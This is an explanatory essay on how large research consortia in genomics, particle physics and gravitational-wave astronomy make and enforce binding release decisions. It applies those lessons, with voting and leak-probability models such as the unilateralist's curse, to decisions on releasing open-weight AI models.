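# How large open research consortia make and enforce collective release decisions

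## What is a collective release decision, and who can make one binding?

In much large-scale research, universities, public laboratories and companies pool staff and money to build a particle detector, sequence a genome or train an AI model, but each keeps its own rules and interests. Together they must decide when to release a result, dataset or model, who gets access to it, and occasionally whether to release it at all. Physicists and geneticists have made these decisions for decades, but open AI projects have done so for only a few years.

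In February 1996, about fifty scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the whole human DNA sequence. By a show of hands, they endorsed a rule that laboratories should put new sequence data online, preferably every day. As Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) recount in *The Bermuda Triangle*, they voted "on a personal basis", and Francis Collins, who directed the American genome centre, later recalled that most people in the room had no authority to decide the matter. The project still released its data quickly, though not always daily.

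In 2022 the company Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c announced the request on Hugging Face's behalf and said the site did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request. Supplying the computing power had given Stability AI less control over release than a vote with no legal weight had over laboratories in six countries.

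### The terms

A *consortium* is a research project that several institutions run jointly and in which none of them employs all the participants. Under the General Conditions for experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, visiting team members stay on the payroll of their own universities (CERN, 2008). In AI, one example is BigScience, the community of over 1,000 researchers who built the language model BLOOM.

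A *collective release decision* is a group's decision on whether, when and to whom to release a result, dataset or model. It must be binding on the group's members, so a vote they may ignore does not count. In December 2020, for example, CERN (2020) announced that the four main collaborations at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had unanimously endorsed a policy of releasing research-quality data, starting about five years after collection.

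A group that does not want to release everything to everyone at once has several options. *Staged release* means releasing in steps, to wider groups or in more capable versions, with a chance to stop between steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this in 2019 with the text-generating model GPT-2. The company published four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, while OpenAI and outside partners did research on it. *Gated access* means giving access only to applicants who win approval or accept terms. For example, according to *Ten simple rules for using public biological data for your research*, a researcher's institution usually has to sign an agreement with the repository and describe the intended use before the researcher can obtain sensitive genetic records, which geneticists call *controlled-access data*.

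An *embargo* is a period in which outsiders may see or use data but may not publish analyses of them. Four of the seven data access agreements in *Benefits and barriers in the design of harmonized access agreements* reserved the first overall analysis for the project that produced the data. *Withholding* is keeping a result or a capability from the public because it could cause harm, not because it is unfinished. A developer can publish a model and still withhold a capability by leaving text about biological hazards out of the training data.

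The *custodian* is whoever physically controls the only or official copy, such as the repository that holds the genetic records. *Defection* is a release, use or refusal by a member or recipient that breaks the group's agreement. Two people interviewed or surveyed for *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reported that recipients of data from dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, had published before the embargo ended. Whether Runway defected depends on what it had promised, which was not clear from the public thread.

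### Open weights, and why nobody can recall them

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, and some code for running it. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. This costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can use the model.

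A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people send requests to it through a website or an API (an interface for programmers). Or it can post the file for download, which makes the model *open-weight*. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep back the training code and data. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can watch how people use the model, repair it for every user at once, or switch it off, but it can do none of this with downloaded copies.

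Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines. For example, Runway later removed the Stable Diffusion 1.5 page it had defended. The removal happened in August 2024, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai's post *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*. But ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers an archival re-upload and links to another copy whose hash, or digital fingerprint, matches that of Runway's original, so the two files are identical.

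The developer also can't count on the safeguards it built in. Anyone who has the weights can train the model a little further on their own examples (*fine-tuning*) to make it answer requests it used to refuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. Researchers are trying to make models more resistant to this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports mixed results. Filtering biohazard text out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as safeguards added after training did, but the best methods for making a trained model forget something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

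A group that releases a model in stages can stop or go back while the model is only hosted, but not after it publishes the weights. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then hosted access, then the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives similar advice, recommending that trusted partners or the public try the hosted model before anyone can download it. Limiting downloads to approved users only partly prevents the weights from spreading. Solaiman points out that those users can share passwords or send the file to a friend, though she still considers the barrier worth having.

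### Three reasons to wait

People may want to delay a release because they fear the result is wrong, want credit for it before others use it, or think it could do harm. People arguing about openness often don't separate these reasons, but a rule that addresses one of them well can be useless for another.

Physics procedures mostly guard against error. None of the review steps at ALICE, one of the four LHC collaborations, is based on the assumption that a correct result would be dangerous. A seven-member Editorial Board reviews papers before they go to a journal, and the ALICE Collaboration's *Document submission to the ALICE Editorial Board* gives the board's task as "effective quality assurance". According to the ALICE Collaboration's *ALICE paper preparation workflow* (2021), members also comment on drafts in at least two rounds, with extra rounds if the text is still changing much, and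 CERN then gives formal approval, usually within days.

Genomics embargoes are mostly about credit. *Controlled Access under Review* explains that funders and projects introduced them because scientists who spend years producing a dataset are reluctant to share it if a faster group can publish the main finding first. *The European Reference Genome Atlas* describes a related right in a decentralised project to sequence European species. Teams could delay the public upload of a genome until their first publication, for at most two years, while colleagues inside the project saw the data immediately.

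The reasons only loosely match the fields, though. The LHC's five-year wait for data also has a credit motive. *LHC experiments and their Open Data* describes it as time for "full understanding, processing and scientific exploitation". In genomics, a 1992 rule of the two American agencies behind the genome project allowed laboratories six months before they had to deposit data, both to verify its accuracy and "to gain some scientific advantage" from the work. Controlled access to genomic data exists to protect the people whose DNA it is, which is also a harm reason, though a narrower one than the worry about dangerous AI.

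For AI models, the dispute is about harm to the public. Even if a model works as intended and its makers get all the credit they want, there may be a case for withholding the weights because someone could use them for a cyberattack or to make a pathogen. Developers can partly address this question by considering *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The Singapore Consensus estimates that the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the added danger of any one release may look small. But the International AI Safety Report warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and this can happen without any single group making a decision that looked reckless.

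The three reasons for delaying a release differ in how the delay ends and what happens if it fails. Checking for error ends when the checks are done, and if a mistake slips through, the collaboration can publish a correction. A credit embargo ends on a date or with a paper. If somebody breaks it, the producers lose credit that matters to their careers, but the public loses little. A delay for fear of harm has no set end. The fear may fade as defences improve or as others publish something equivalent, or it may not fade at all, and a correction cannot undo a breach. So the fact that physicists can hold a paper for some weeks of review does not show that an AI consortium could hold a dangerous model for years.

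### What makes a decision binding

Four things can make a consortium member comply with a release decision they disagree with: someone else's control of the only copy of the material, control of money or equipment, control of credit and membership, and law or contract.

A custodian that holds the only copy can withhold it without anyone else's agreement. A genetic repository can turn an applicant away, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user. But joint work tends to create more copies. Partners who train a model together need its weights to work on it, and Runway evidently had a full set of the weights for Stable Diffusion. Once several members can each publish alone, a decision to withhold lasts only as long as all of them agree.

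The Bermuda vote got its force from funding. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that the agreed principles carried little legal or policy weight until the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the US National Institutes of Health made them conditions of their grants. These two funders paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. The American pilot grants ran for two years, with a third depending on performance, so a laboratory that ignored the rule risked losing the third year. Control over equipment can also make a decision binding. CERN, for example, allocates the time on its particle beams, and experiments cannot run without it. But funders and equipment owners can only withhold what they have not yet provided. When Runway's chief executive thanked Stability AI for a "compute donation", the computing was already done, so Stability AI could no longer threaten to withhold it,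 whatever conditions came with it.

A consortium can bind people who want to belong by controlling credit and membership. ALICE requires all authors to approve a paper before the Editorial Board considers it, so a physicist who wants a collaboration paper needs colleagues' approval. In the genome project, Robert Waterston, who led one of the largest sequencing centres, remembered that unreleased data "didn't count" towards the shared sequence, and a Wellcome Trust official recalled that the big centres would have gone ahead regardless of any that refused to cooperate. China could join in 1999 only if its funders accepted daily release. These pressures work only if the consortium is the best place to earn credit. A company that can publish a model under its own name and get the attention itself, as Runway did, has much less to fear from exclusion.

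Law and contract bind physics collaborations less than an outsider might expect. The memorandum of understanding that sets up an experiment at CERN states that it is "not legally binding"; the parties merely recognise that success depends on their keeping to it. The CMS Collaboration's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which covers the running of another LHC detector, has nearly the same clause. If a member defaults, the collaboration and CERN's management deal with it first, followed if necessary by a board of the funding agencies. CERN's General Conditions are binding, and a dispute that the parties cannot settle goes to the President of the CERN Council for a final ruling. The Conditions cover safety, insurance and equipment in detail, but on publication they mainly require institutions to strive to publish in open-access journals, and they leave the collaboration free to organise itself.

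Legal terms can also favour release. CERN's founding convention obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, which would be hard to reconcile with keeping any of them secret. The licence on Stable Diffusion may similarly have weakened Stability AI's position. Runway's chief executive pointed to this licence, a *behavioural-use licence* (RAIL), which lets anyone use a model but forbids certain harmful uses. A passage that one commenter quoted from it also allows anyone to distribute modified versions. If that licence covered version 1.5, the only public written agreement gave Runway permission to publish.

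## Why is it easier to agree to share than to agree to hold back?

A laboratory that ignored the Human Genome Project's rule on daily release held back only its own sequence. The other laboratories' data still went online, anyone waiting for the missing stretch could see that it was missing, and the laboratory could upload it late. An agreement to withhold an AI model is much more fragile. One member can make the whole model public by uploading it, however well the others guard their copies, and can't take it back. If a member shares a copy privately, the others may never find out.

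Suppose twenty institutions take part and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking the agreement. If they agreed to share data and each holds a twentieth of it, they should expect about 2% of the data to go unshared. If they agreed to withhold a model and each has a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If the 2% is a yearly risk, the chance of a leak within five years is 87%. With only three holders, the one-year chance is 6%, which is one reason to limit or split custody of a model.

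The 2% is invented, and evidence on real leak rates is thin. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated rates of about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year from three secrets that insiders exposed: an American surveillance programme, a study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates are deliberately low because Grimes counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. But the sample includes only secrets that came out, so typical rates could be lower still. At the highest of these rates, an institution where eighty people can copy the weights has about a 2% chance of a leak each year, compared with about 0.1% if only five people can.

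Agreements are also easier to leave than to form. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a mathematical study of negotiation, notes that an agreement needs every party's signature, while any single party can usually withdraw unless a court or a deposit keeps it from leaving. It gives the Paris climate agreement as an example. After a member leaves a data-sharing agreement, the remaining members still have a useful pool of data, but if a member with a copy leaves an agreement to withhold, the others have nothing left to enforce.

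### The unilateralist's curse

A group can release too much even if every member is careful, honest and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so the group acts too often. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

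The idea comes from auctions. When bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most, and so tends to overpay. Similarly, the first person to release something tends to be whoever most overestimated the benefits of releasing it.

In the model, a release has a true value *V*, which is positive if the release does more good than harm. Each of *N* members sees only *V* plus a random error, and makes the release if that estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one member wrongly favours a harmful release, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are independent, that everyone cares only about the common good, and that the release has the same value whoever makes it.

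Suppose five members each estimate the value of a release whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A member will favour the release only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time, so each member has an 84% chance of getting the answer right. But the chance that all five get it right is only 0.84⁵, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one of them releases. With ten members, that chance rises to 82%.

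### How many votes should a release need?

Suppose the same five members vote and all obey the result. The table shows how often the group would make each kind of mistake if each member voted according to their own estimate.

| Votes needed to release | Chance of approving a harmful release (true value −1) | Chance of blocking a beneficial release (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 0.01% |
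| Three | 3% | 3% |
| Four | 0.3% | 18% |
| Five | 0.01% | 58% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates harmful releases, but it gives every member a veto, so the most pessimistic member decides and useful releases can be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Majority rule limits both mistakes, so a group that considers them equally bad should choose it.

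Wrongly releasing a dangerous AI model is probably worse than wrongly withholding one. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, worked out a voting rule for a similar imbalance in geoengineering, where a country could cheaply cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If overshooting does three times as much harm as undershooting by the same amount, the best rule in the model requires three quarters of the votes for any increase. Weitzman called the factor of three somewhat arbitrary. The same rule lets a quarter of the voters bring the level back down, but no vote can recall published weights. That is a reason to treat a mistaken release of weights as even more harmful, and to require a larger majority.

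People may not vote according to their own estimates, though. Under unanimity, a member with doubts might reason that their vote matters only if the other four are in favour, in which case the release is probably fine, and so vote yes. If several members think this way, a harmful release can pass with everyone's approval. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that in a model of juries, this reasoning can make unanimity prone to both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that majority rule does much better. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many laboratory participants did vote to convict against their own information, as the theory predicts, but that groups of three and six still made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

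When the group picks its rule also matters. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg describe an older argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that people should choose a voting rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. If a consortium waits until it has a finished model, its members will already know what they want the rule to produce.

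### Talking, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which members should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

Members can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. If the dispute is about disclosing something dangerous, the briefing is itself a disclosure. In an AI consortium, members who want to test the model on their own machines before they vote need copies, and every extra copy raises the chance of a leak.

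If members can't talk to each other, each can discount their own estimate of a release's value by assuming it is the highest in the group, and release only if the expected value is still positive. In an example where good and bad releases are equally common, a member should require an estimate above 0.54 if there are two members and above 1 if there are four. With four members, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead from about 50% to 9%, while a release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

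That is a very good bargain in theory, but people are bad at this kind of reasoning. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports results from a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman in which buyers bid 3.78 on average, when fully correcting for the winner's curse would have lowered their bids to about 3. In a version where the right correction would have raised bids to about 1, they bid 0.74. Someone deciding whether to publish a model has even less information, because nobody tells them the distribution of errors or how many others hold a copy.

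The remaining option is for members to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act on that. Even letting the tallest member decide would reduce the chance of a harmful release in the five-member example from 58% to 16%. The difficulty is getting members to comply. Bostrom and colleagues consider a country that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that there may be grounds for excluding it from the vote. Excluding a consortium member who already has the weights would achieve little, because that member could still release them.

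### Shared evidence and rival interests

Members of a consortium rarely form independent opinions, because they read the same test results and talk to one another. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position, so misleading evidence misleads everyone at once.

Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote less reliable. If the errors in the five-member example have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one member favours the harmful release falls from 58% to 41%, while the chance that a majority does rises from 3% to 11%. If all the errors are identical, both figures are 16%, the same as for one member deciding alone. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. A good briefing makes everyone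 better informed, but it also makes their remaining mistakes more alike. A consortium might do better to have separate teams test a model and record their conclusions before discussing them.

The assumption that everyone wants the common good is harder to defend. A company that releases a model gets the attention and the customers, while the harm falls mostly on other people. Weitzman calls the equivalent problem in geoengineering "free driving". If acting is cheap and hard to reverse, the party that wants the most intervention gets its way, and everyone else has to live with the result.

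*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory test of this. Each group had six players, and each player was a team of two people. Two players wanted a total contribution of 2, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A total of 6 would have earned the group the most money. The groups averaged 9.8, with most of it contributed by the players who wanted 10, and earned 82% of the maximum possible. When players could also cancel out one another's contributions, the average fell to about 6, but the totals varied so widely that earnings dropped to 34% of the maximum.

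Players who wanted 10 and got it had not misjudged anything, so advising them to be humbler about their estimates would not have changed their behaviour. A group whose members have rival interests needs a decision rule and some way to enforce it. Weitzman's proposal therefore includes an executive body that can penalise countries that ignore the vote, though he concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents.

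### When acting alone does good

A rule against acting alone can also stop people from revealing things that the public ought to know. All three leaks that Grimes studied exposed serious wrongdoing. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably opposed the leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

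"The Unilateralist's Curse" answers that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate, including members of the public, might have backed Ellsberg. It also allows that the curse may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

Hornbein (2020) takes that concession much further in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*. Hornbein argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of losing their funding, and that a general principle of conformity would add to it. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but wants people to argue from the specific harm rather than from a general rule. One commenter replied with the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Another pointed out that the model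 doesn't apply to Ellsberg's colleagues, because they were involved in what the Pentagon Papers revealed and so were hardly judging the common good.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because the drug must go through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three.

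This seems right for open weights, where no later trial can catch the mistake, but it doesn't justify silencing members. A consortium can forbid members to upload a model and still let them warn the public that it is dangerous. Ellsberg's case supports only the freedom to warn.

Holding back a release also achieves less when the release would add little risk beyond that of models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports on OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Even if every member of a consortium had agreed to withhold a comparable model at that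 time, they could have kept back very little that was not already openly available.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues formally that withholding delays only those who have no other route to the capability. Well-funded attackers may find a substitute sooner than the volunteers who maintain vulnerable software. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders early access before a public release in 31%, keeping access gated in 18%, and releasing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are weak evidence of how often each policy is right in practice. Gating did best where casual misuse was severe and determined attackers were slow to find substitutes. Early access helps only if defenders are quick. If they take two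 years on average to deploy protections and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works about 11% of the time.

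## How does a physics collaboration decide that a result may go out?

At ALICE, which has about 2,000 members, a draft paper passes through a series of small committees, any of which can send it back. Every member gets two chances to comment, but the collaboration does not vote on its papers. The current rules, in the constitution of ALICE (2024), replaced a very similar policy from ALICE (2019).

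### One paper's route

Suppose a few ALICE physicists want to measure how often a certain particle emerges from collisions of lead nuclei. They must do the analysis inside one of the collaboration's Physics Working Groups, because ALICE won't present or publish results from outside them. They write an internal *analysis note* containing everything a colleague would need to reproduce the work, including the data, the software versions and the estimates of uncertainty. The group's conveners appoint a review committee to follow the analysis critically as it proceeds.

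The physicists then present the result at the Physics Forum, a meeting open to all members. If the conveners and the Forum approve, the figures get the label "ALICE Preliminary", and members can show them at conferences before any paper exists. If someone later finds an error that invalidates a figure's message, ALICE withdraws the figure and documents the error in a note.

A paper also needs the agreement of the Physics Board, which coordinates the collaboration's analyses and can require rival teams to merge theirs. A small paper committee writes the draft. The Editorial Board then appoints internal reviewers, including both experts and non-experts on the subject. When the reviewers are satisfied, the board sends the draft to the whole collaboration for ten working days. It also asks up to five institutes to comment in detail, which makes it less likely that everyone will leave the careful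 reading to someone else. The paper committee answers the comments, and a revised draft circulates for at least five more working days.

Once the Editorial Board has done a last check and CERN has approved the paper, the board's chair sends it to a journal and posts it as a preprint, without waiting for the journal's referees. All members can read the referees' reports, and if the reports lead to major changes, the collaboration gets another five working days to comment. The first two comment periods together take three weeks, though ALICE's Management Board can approve a faster route in exceptional circumstances.

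ATLAS, a larger LHC experiment, follows much the same route, according to *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication Process* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020). ATLAS sets up a separate editorial board for each paper before anyone starts drafting, and that board decides whether the analysis is worth publishing in the proposed form. The draft circulates to the collaboration twice, with a meeting after each circulation. The chair of the publications committee then signs off, followed by the spokesperson (the collaboration's elected leader) or a delegate. The committee's chair also drafts the publication policy, which ATLAS's Collaboration Board must approve (IFAE, *Aurelio Juste starts as Chair of the ATLAS Publication Committee*, 2024). The review load is heavy because ATLAS has regularly published more than 100 journal articles a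 year (University of Liverpool, *Elected ATLAS Publication committee chair*).

### Who can stop a paper?

In ALICE, the conveners, the Physics Board, the internal reviewers and the Editorial Board can each refuse to pass a draft on, but an individual member can't. On its web page, the Editorial Board asks for approval from "all authors" before a document reaches it, but that probably suits technical notes with few authors. The constitution's procedure for physics papers doesn't include polling the full author list. Members who object can argue their case during the comment periods and, if they lose, take their names off the paper.

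The spokesperson is the final arbiter of any dispute about a paper. Under ALICE's 2019 policy the spokesperson also settled conflicts over individual figures, but the physics coordinator now does this. In principle an objector can still seek review of any Editorial Board decision by the Management Board and ultimately the Collaboration Board.

Each institute with at least three members holding doctorates sends its team leader to the Collaboration Board, smaller institutes can share a seat, and junior members elect three representatives. The board elects the spokesperson for a single three-year term by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, and CERN's management must endorse the choice. Changing the publication policy requires the same majority. ATLAS's board elects a spokesperson every two years, for at most two terms, according to ATLAS's *The Collaboration*. In CMS, a candidate for spokesperson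 needs only half the votes, with a runoff if nobody reaches that, according to a comparison by Alex Kluge.

Requiring every committee to agree resembles a unanimity rule, which stops mistakes but also tends to block sound results. Physicists soften it in several ways. A refusal usually leads to more work on the draft, one person can break a deadlock, and silence often counts as consent. For example, if a convener ignores a reminder to review a conference talk, ALICE's Conference Committee can approve the talk alone.

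CERN's *EP publishing policy* requires anyone publishing an experimental physics paper based on work at the laboratory to notify two senior managers at least a week before submission. Either of them can approve the paper, send it for further internal refereeing, or hold it while CERN consults the collaboration's management. If neither replies within the week, the paper can go out. CERN doesn't normally expect to order more refereeing for large collaborations that already review their papers thoroughly.

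The hold therefore gives CERN time for a conversation, and the policy doesn't mention a permanent ban. Publishing by default makes sense when the main danger is a mistake that somebody can correct later. A consortium worried about releasing dangerous model weights would want to withhold by default, so that a missed email could not count as permission.

### Hiding the answer until the method is fixed

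Colleagues can find mistakes in a draft, but they may not notice that the analysts stopped looking for them once the answer matched their expectations. Physicists guard against this with *blind analysis*, which hides the answer until the method is fixed. A team searching for a new particle might avoid looking at data in the range where the particle would appear, and choose its selection rules using simulations and the data on either side. A team measuring a single quantity can have someone add a secret offset to the result. Once reviewers accept the method, the team "opens the box" by revealing the answer, and is expected to report whatever it finds.

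The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measures how muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. Two physicists outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the exact figure secret. In February 2021 the collaboration agreed that its analysis was ready, learned the figure, and saw its result for the first time. It published the result in April.

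Blinding also changes the release decision, because members who commit to publishing before they know the answer can't let their support depend on whether they like it. For the same reason, Buchanan and Tullock advise groups to choose a voting rule before members know which side of a dispute they will be on. Blinding works because members can judge the method without seeing the answer, but people deciding whether an AI model is safe to release have to look at what it can do.

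### LIGO's rehearsal

The LIGO collaboration, which uses a pair of American detectors to search for gravitational waves (ripples in space itself), tested both its people and its analysis with secret fake signals. A few members were authorised to create one by moving the detectors' mirrors, and everyone else knew that this might happen. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared, apparently from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, and physicists nicknamed it the Big Dog. LIGO and its European partner Virgo spent about six months analysing it and drafted a journal paper. In March 2011 several hundred members met in Arcadia, California, to find out whether the signal was real, and learned that it was fake.

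Harry Collins, a sociologist who had followed the field for decades, watched this from inside and described it in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog*. The physicists argued at length about the odds of a false alarm, which they estimated by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's and counting how often noise matched by chance. But the Big Dog's own trace in one detector could match noise in the other, producing spurious coincidences that they called "little dogs". Counting these was more cautious but made the signal look less convincing. The drill let the collaboration have this argument before a real discovery depended on it. It may also have discouraged leaks, since anyone who tipped off a journalist might have been announcing an exercise.

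A real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, while staff were still completing tests before a new observing run. The leaders first established that nobody had injected it. They then kept the detectors' settings unchanged while they gathered more data, and 16 days of joint observations showed that noise would produce such a match less than once in 203,000 years. Meanwhile they privately alerted dozens of astronomy groups that had signed confidentiality agreements, so that the groups could search the sky for a matching flash.

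Internal reviewers checked the analysis and members commented on successive drafts. The collaborations submitted the paper on 21 January 2016 and announced the discovery on 11 February, the day the journal published it. Unlike ALICE and ATLAS, they waited for the journal's referees before going public. Collins's *Gravity's Kiss* (2017) follows these five months from the inside. More than a thousand people knew about the signal. Rumours got out early, but the full result did not leak before the announcement. Those who knew had good reason to be patient, because they all expected their names to be on the paper.

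### Why thousands of physicists comply

ATLAS brings together more than 170 institutions in 40 countries, and no single employer can give all of its members orders. A group that quarrels with the collaboration can't build another detector like the one ATLAS uses, which is 44 metres long, weighs 7,000 tonnes and has about 100 million channels, according to *Large Collaborative international scientific endeavours and open science* (Wells, 2024).

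Access to data comes with membership. ALICE opens all its data to every member, but a new institute usually pays an entry fee of at least 50,000 Swiss francs, and member institutes share the running costs and staff the shifts. Thousands of people can therefore reach unpublished data, much as every partner in an AI project may have the weights. But a member would struggle to use the data alone, because analysing collisions takes detailed knowledge of the detector that is spread across the collaboration. CERN (2020) warns outsiders that they will lack the "tacit knowledge" built up over decades. Someone who gets hold of a model's weights can use the model while knowing very little about how its developers trained it.

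Authorship is the other main incentive. In ALICE, physicists qualify to sign papers after a year's membership and doctoral students after six months. Students must also do six months of service work, such as maintaining equipment, and can lose their signing rights if they don't. Members can sign only while their institute is in good standing. Physicists who leave stay on the author list for another twelve months, which rewards their past work and gives them a reason to leave on good terms. ATLAS also makes members qualify. More than 2,500 of its over 6,000 active members are authors, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025).

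These rules reward people for running the experiment, so a physicist can sign a paper without having worked on its analysis. IUPAP (2008), the international union of physicists, proposed a narrower guideline, that authorship should follow public rules and go to those who contributed significantly to the study. But the broad list gives the collaboration more influence over its members, because their names go on nearly every paper and they lose far more than one publication if they fall out with it.

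Members also can't use ALICE data in their own papers until the collaboration has published them. Student theses are a partial exception. A thesis can contain unapproved results, labelled "This Thesis" so that nobody mistakes them for ALICE's. The student's advisor and team leader must make sure the thesis is posted on CERN's public document server. The constitution sets no specific penalty for showing an unapproved result elsewhere. The Collaboration Board can suspend an entire institute, but only if two thirds of all eligible voters support it. Day-to-day compliance seems to depend much more on what members would lose than on formal punishment.

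Sociologists disagree about how far incentives explain this. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Karin Knorr Cetina drew on years of observation at CERN to describe particle physics as communitarian. In her account, members share credit through a collective author list, and constant meetings and reports take over much of the role that a chain of command would have elsewhere. She argues that members cooperate largely because they have come to see knowledge as produced by the experiment rather than by individuals.

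Wesley Shrum, Joel Genuth and Ivan Chompalov compared 53 collaborations in physics and neighbouring sciences in *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007). They found particle physics unusual in that its decisions were highly participatory, yet it controlled data and publication collectively. In some other fields, teams controlled the data from their own instruments. They treat the particle physics arrangement as one of several forms of organisation, and connect such forms to the practical needs of the work. No team working on a particle detector can get a physics result from its own component alone.

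Both studies draw mainly on experiments that predate the LHC's first collisions. Their two explanations could both be partly true. If shared culture were enough, ALICE probably wouldn't need 46 pages of rules on fees, shifts and signatures. But no rule makes physicists read a colleague's draft carefully. For AI consortia, the practical explanation is more worrying, because a partner with a complete set of weights already has a usable product.

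### Releasing the data

CERN's proposal that the LHC collaborations give research-quality data to everyone threatened one of the main benefits of membership. *Designing and implementing the LHC Open Data policy at CERN* (Boyd, 2023) describes about a year of discussions. People who had designed and built the detectors did not want to lose "ownership" of their data, and managers feared that physicists would stop helping to run the experiments if they could analyse the data without contributing. Others worried that outsiders would make spurious claims. These objections support Shrum and colleagues' view, since the managers evidently did not trust communal spirit alone to keep people doing shifts.

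One collaboration's openness could also put pressure on the rest, so CERN pushed for a common policy. Boyd considers the delay before release "key" to overcoming resistance. The policy sorts data into four levels:

| Level | Kind of data | Rule in the 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results and supporting data | Public at publication |
| 2 | Simplified data for teaching | Each experiment sets the schedule |
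| 3 | Processed data suitable for research | Releases aim to begin within five years of the end of a run |
| 4 | Raw detector data | No general release, but experiments may release samples |

Most of the argument was about level 3 data. An experiment can hold these data back for longer if its members are still working on them, and it doesn't have to release the full datasets until the collaboration closes. The four collaborations unanimously agreed to a promise that left each considerable control over timing. Members also face restrictions that outsiders don't. For example, ALICE asks members who plan a paper based on its open data to present their plans at the Physics Forum before they submit it.

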